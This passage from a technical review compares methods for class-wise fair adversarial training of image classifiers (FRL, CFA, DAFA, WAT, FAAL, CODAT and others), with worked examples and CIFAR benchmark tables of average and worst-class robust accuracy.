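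With two classes, a larger budget moves the boundary in favour of the class that gets it. Suppose the classes have means of −2 and +2 and standard deviations of 1. If the training budget is 0.5 for the left-hand class and 1 for the right-hand class, the attacked means are −1.5 and +1, and the best boundary is at −0.25. Clean error falls from 2.3% to 1.2% for the class with the larger budget and rises to 4.0% for the other. This supports the rule in FRL and DAFA.

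With ten classes, the result depends on the training loss. When Lee and colleagues applied DAFA's budgets without its loss weights, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with TRADES but fell from 18.3% to 15.2% with PGD training. Worst-class clean accuracy in the PGD network also fell, from 64.6% to 54.9%. That drop fits their suggestion that the network assigns the area around the clean images to a third class. TRADES also trains on clean images, which should prevent this.

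To test this, they changed PGD training to use a random point between each clean image and its attacked version. With this change, DAFA's larger budgets for hard classes raised worst-class accuracy by about 2 points. This supports their explanation, though average robust accuracy under the modified training was only about 42%.

The findings agree for PGD training. Wei and colleagues gained 2.7 points on the worst class by giving hard classes smaller budgets, and Lee and colleagues lost 3 points by giving them larger ones. The rules conflict only for TRADES, where CFA's budgets raised worst-class accuracy by 0.8 points and DAFA's by 2.3. Both gains are modest given the standard deviation across training runs or checkpoints, which was about half a point for CFA and one point for DAFA. Changing the loss weights had a much larger effect. DAFA's loss weights alone raised worst-class accuracy to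 28.1%, and adding its budgets brought it to 30.5%.

Wei and colleagues attribute FRL's success to reduced robust overfitting in hard classes, but their figures give this limited support. FRL's worst-class accuracy was 4.6 points higher than TRADES's at the last checkpoint and already 3.7 points higher at the best one.

### Training for the worst class

The methods so far keep the average as the main objective and adjust it. Li and Liu's method, worst-class adversarial training (WAT), replaces it with

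$$\min_\theta\max_{k\in\{0,\dots,K\}}\rho_k(\theta),$$

where $\rho_k$ is the expected worst-case loss of class $k$ and $\rho_0$ is the average over all classes. Training on whichever class is currently the worst would make the network jump from one class to another. WAT instead trains on a weighted sum of all the losses, using the Hedge algorithm from game theory to set the weights:

$$w_k^t\propto\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s<t}L_k^s\Big).$$

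$L_k^s$ is the loss of class $k$ on held-out images in epoch $s$. The weights depend on the whole history of losses, so a lasting difference between classes affects them much more than one epoch with an unusually high loss. Suppose cat's loss stayed at 2.0 and automobile's at 0.8. With $\eta=0.1$, cat would have 3.3 times automobile's weight after ten epochs and about 400 times after 50. In practice, the extra weight should lower cat's loss and slow this growth.

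The constant $\eta$ controls the trade-off. These are Li and Liu's results for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Average robust (%) | Worst-class robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.6 | 21.7 |
| WAT, $\eta=0.01$ | 47.7 | 22.6 |
| WAT, $\eta=0.05$ | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| WAT, $\eta=0.1$ | 46.0 | 30.1 |
| WAT, $\eta=0.5$ | 44.0 | 31.1 |

Going from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers average accuracy by 1 point and raises worst-class accuracy by 2 points, while going from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the average by 2 more points and raises the worst class by only 1.

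Li and Liu also prove a bound on the worst class's loss on new data. It contains a sampling term, $3\sqrt{K\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ for losses between 0 and 1, where $K$ is the number of classes, $n$ the number of training images and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. For $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the term rises from 0.06 with ten classes to 0.18 with 100, because each class has fewer images. Another term depends on how flexible the network is and is probably much larger for a deep network, so the bound gives little information about actual accuracy.

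### Limits on the class weights

Training for the worst possible mixture of classes can be too pessimistic, since that mixture may consist of a single class. Distributionally robust optimisation restricts the mixtures to those close to a chosen starting distribution, here equal weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, use this idea in a method called FAAL:

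$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q:\,\text{KL}(u,q)\le\tau}\;\sum_k q_k\,\rho_k(\theta).$$

Here $q$ is a list of class weights that sum to 1, and $u$ gives every class the same weight. With ten classes and $\tau=0.5$, the value used for fine-tuning, one class can receive at most about 57% of the weight. With $\tau=0$, the method is ordinary PGD training.

FAAL computes new class weights for every batch, after PGD has computed the perturbations. It bases the weights on each class's highest wrong-class probability minus its correct-class probability, and applies them to the cross-entropy loss. It uses only the current batch, so it needs no held-out images. It can fine-tune an already trained robust network in two epochs, whereas its developers used 80 for FRL.

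CODAT, the method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, measures the distance between the weights differently, with the $\chi^2$-divergence:

$$\sum_k\frac{(q_k-1/K)^2}{1/K}\le\eta.$$

The best weights then have an explicit formula. If $\bar\rho$ is the average of the class losses and $V$ their variance,

$$q_k=\frac1K\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{V}}\,(\rho_k-\bar\rho)\right),$$

and the objective becomes $\bar\rho+\sqrt{\eta V}$, the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation across classes.

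In the three-class example, the losses for cat, dog and automobile were 1.9, 1.3 and 0.7 with setting A of the model's weights, and 2.1, 1.0 and 0.5 with setting B. B has the lower average loss, 1.2 against 1.3, so it is better under ordinary average-loss training. With $\eta=0.5$, CODAT's objective is 1.65 for A and 1.67 for B, so A is narrowly better. CODAT's class weights at A are 0.62 for cat, 0.33 for dog and 0.04 for automobile.

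The formula allows negative weights. At $\eta=1$, automobile's weight in the same example is −0.07, so training would lower the objective by making the network worse at automobiles. The paper typically uses values of $\eta$ below 1, which makes negative weights less likely. With $\eta=0.5$, a class gets a negative weight only if its loss is more than 1.4 standard deviations below the average.

Ma and colleagues' earlier method penalises the variance of the class losses, with an objective of the form $\bar\rho+\lambda V$. Its effective class weights are $\frac1K\big(1+2\lambda(\rho_k-\bar\rho)\big)$, so they become more equal as the losses do. CODAT's weights depend on how many standard deviations a class's loss is from the average, so they can stay unequal even when the losses are close. Both methods' penalties fall if the loss on an easy class rises towards the average, whereas WAT's objective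 does not reward this.

### Penalising confusion, and changing labels

Jin and colleagues' 2025 method, *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, adds a penalty on the spectral norm of the robust confusion matrix:

$$\min_\theta\;\rho(\theta)+\lambda\,\|C_\theta\|_2.$$

With two classes, if the matrix contains only the error rates, $a$ for one class and $b$ for the other, its spectral norm is the larger of $a$ and $b$, which is the worst class's error. With $K$ classes, no class's error can exceed $\sqrt K$ times the norm. For ten classes, a norm of 0.25 limits every class's error to 79%. This bound is loose, but lowering the norm lowers it.

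The penalty raised worst-class accuracy by 13 points over TRADES. Benz and colleagues had also tried using the confusion matrix as a penalty, but their version either greatly lowered overall accuracy or hardly reduced the differences between classes.

Other methods change the training labels. Zhao and colleagues' distillation method gives hard classes sharper labels and easy classes softer ones. DPLS, which slightly narrowed the gap in PGD training, instead softens the labels of hard images. TRIX, from 2025, also varies the attack, training hard classes against ordinary attacks and easy classes against weaker ones that target a randomly chosen wrong label.

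### Comparisons under matched conditions

Results from different papers are hard to compare. Even for the same network and attack, the worst-class figure for PGD training is 12.9% in one paper and 20.1% in another. Zhang and colleagues use the lower figure as the baseline for FAAL, which reached 33.7%. The CFA results in their table match Wei and colleagues' published figures to every digit that both give, so those results may not come from a new training run.

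Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by training ResNet-18 with each method on the same schedule. They tested the networks with Adaptive Auto Attack at 0.031 and averaged the results over the last five epochs of three runs. The last column is a minimum, calculated from the changes in average and worst-class accuracy.

| Method | Average clean (%) | Worst-class clean (%) | Average robust (%) | Worst-class robust (%) | Mean robust loss of the other nine classes (points) |
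|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0 | 65.7 | 49.8 | 21.3 | – |
| FRL | 80.7 | 71.3 | 47.6 | 26.5 | 3.0 |
| CFA | 76.8 | 60.0 | 48.3 | 27.0 | 2.3 |
| WAT | 80.4 | 68.9 | 47.0 | 28.8 | 4.0 |
| DAFA | 81.6 | 67.9 | 49.1 | 30.5 | 1.9 |

DAFA has the highest robust accuracy on the worst class, and only TRADES has a higher average. DAFA leads WAT by 1.7 points on the worst class, which is not much larger than the standard deviations of the two results (1.0 and 1.3), but its lead over WAT on the average is clear. The comparison comes from DAFA's developers and uses their training schedule, which may suit the other methods less well.

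*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* also compares methods on ResNet-18, using AutoAttack at 8/255. Pethick and colleagues' method, CFOL, also trains for the worst class.

| Method | Average clean (%) | Average robust (%) | Worst-class robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8 | 47.0 | 18.8 |
| TRADES | 82.4 | 49.5 | 24.5 |
| FRL | 83.5 | 46.1 | 26.4 |
| CFOL | 81.4 | 43.0 | 22.1 |
| WAT | 80.1 | 46.8 | 30.9 |
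| CODAT | 80.6 | 46.6 | 32.3 |

CODAT raises worst-class accuracy by 13.5 points over PGD training and lowers average accuracy by only 0.4 points. Its worst-class accuracy is 1.4 points higher than WAT's, a difference of about one standard error for a class with 1,000 test images.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10 that they had already trained with PGD. The attack is again AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its own weights.

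| Fine-tuning | Average clean (%) | Average robust (%) | Worst-class robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 52.5 | 24.4 |
| FRL, limits of 5 points | 83.3 | 47.0 | 33.1 |
| FRL, limits of 7 points | 85.1 | 49.6 | 31.7 |
| FAAL | 86.2 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| FAAL with AWP | 85.5 | 52.5 | 36.9 |

The last row's gain of 12.5 points on the worst class, with no loss of average robustness, includes the effect of adding AWP, which raises average robustness by itself. The fair starting point is therefore a network that already uses AWP. For a TRADES network trained with AWP, the same fine-tuning raised worst-class accuracy from 25.8% to 37.0% and lowered the average from 56.2% to 53.9%.

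Some papers combine average and worst-class accuracy in a single score. Li and Liu's $\rho$ (unrelated to the loss $\rho_k$) is the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. For DAFA in Lee and colleagues' comparison, the rounded terms are $0.43-0.02$, and the unrounded terms give about 0.42. CODAT's "fairness elasticity coefficient" is $e^\rho$, so it gives the same ranking of methods.

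These scores can be very high for tiny gains when the worst class's accuracy starts near zero. On CIFAR-100, WAT raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 1% to 3%, which gives $\rho=1.97$, almost six times its score on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so the gain is two images. None of the methods in these comparisons raised the worst CIFAR-100 class above 3% under the strongest attacks.

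### Which classes pay

When a method raises the worst class and lowers the average, the other classes must lose more in total than the worst class gains. Benz and colleagues' method takes weight from every class above the average, whether or not it resembles cat. This is an inefficient way to help cat, since attacks rarely turn a cat into a truck. DAFA takes weight mostly from other animals and lowers the average much less, but some of those animals are also hard classes, and taking too much from them can create a new worst class. With DAFA's transfer constant $\lambda$ at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, worst-class robust accuracy was 30.5%, 32.0% and 29.3%, while the average fell from 49.1% to 48.4% and then 47.4%.

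Some of the loss can be in clean accuracy instead. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, CFA lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points on average and 5.7 points on the worst class. In Wei and colleagues' own experiments with TRADES, the losses were only 1.9 and 1.6 points. In the matched comparison, FRL lowered average clean accuracy by 1.3 points but raised worst-class clean accuracy by 5.6 points, so accuracy fell on easier classes.

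The correction that lowered average accuracy the least in these experiments used DAFA's loss weights with PGD training and left the perturbation budgets unchanged. Worst-class robust accuracy rose from 18.3% to 25.5%, while average robust accuracy fell by 0.1 points (the rounded figures are 48.7% and 48.5%). Average clean accuracy stayed at 84.7%, and worst-class clean accuracy rose from 64.6% to 69.1%. The other nine classes lost just under a point of robust accuracy each.
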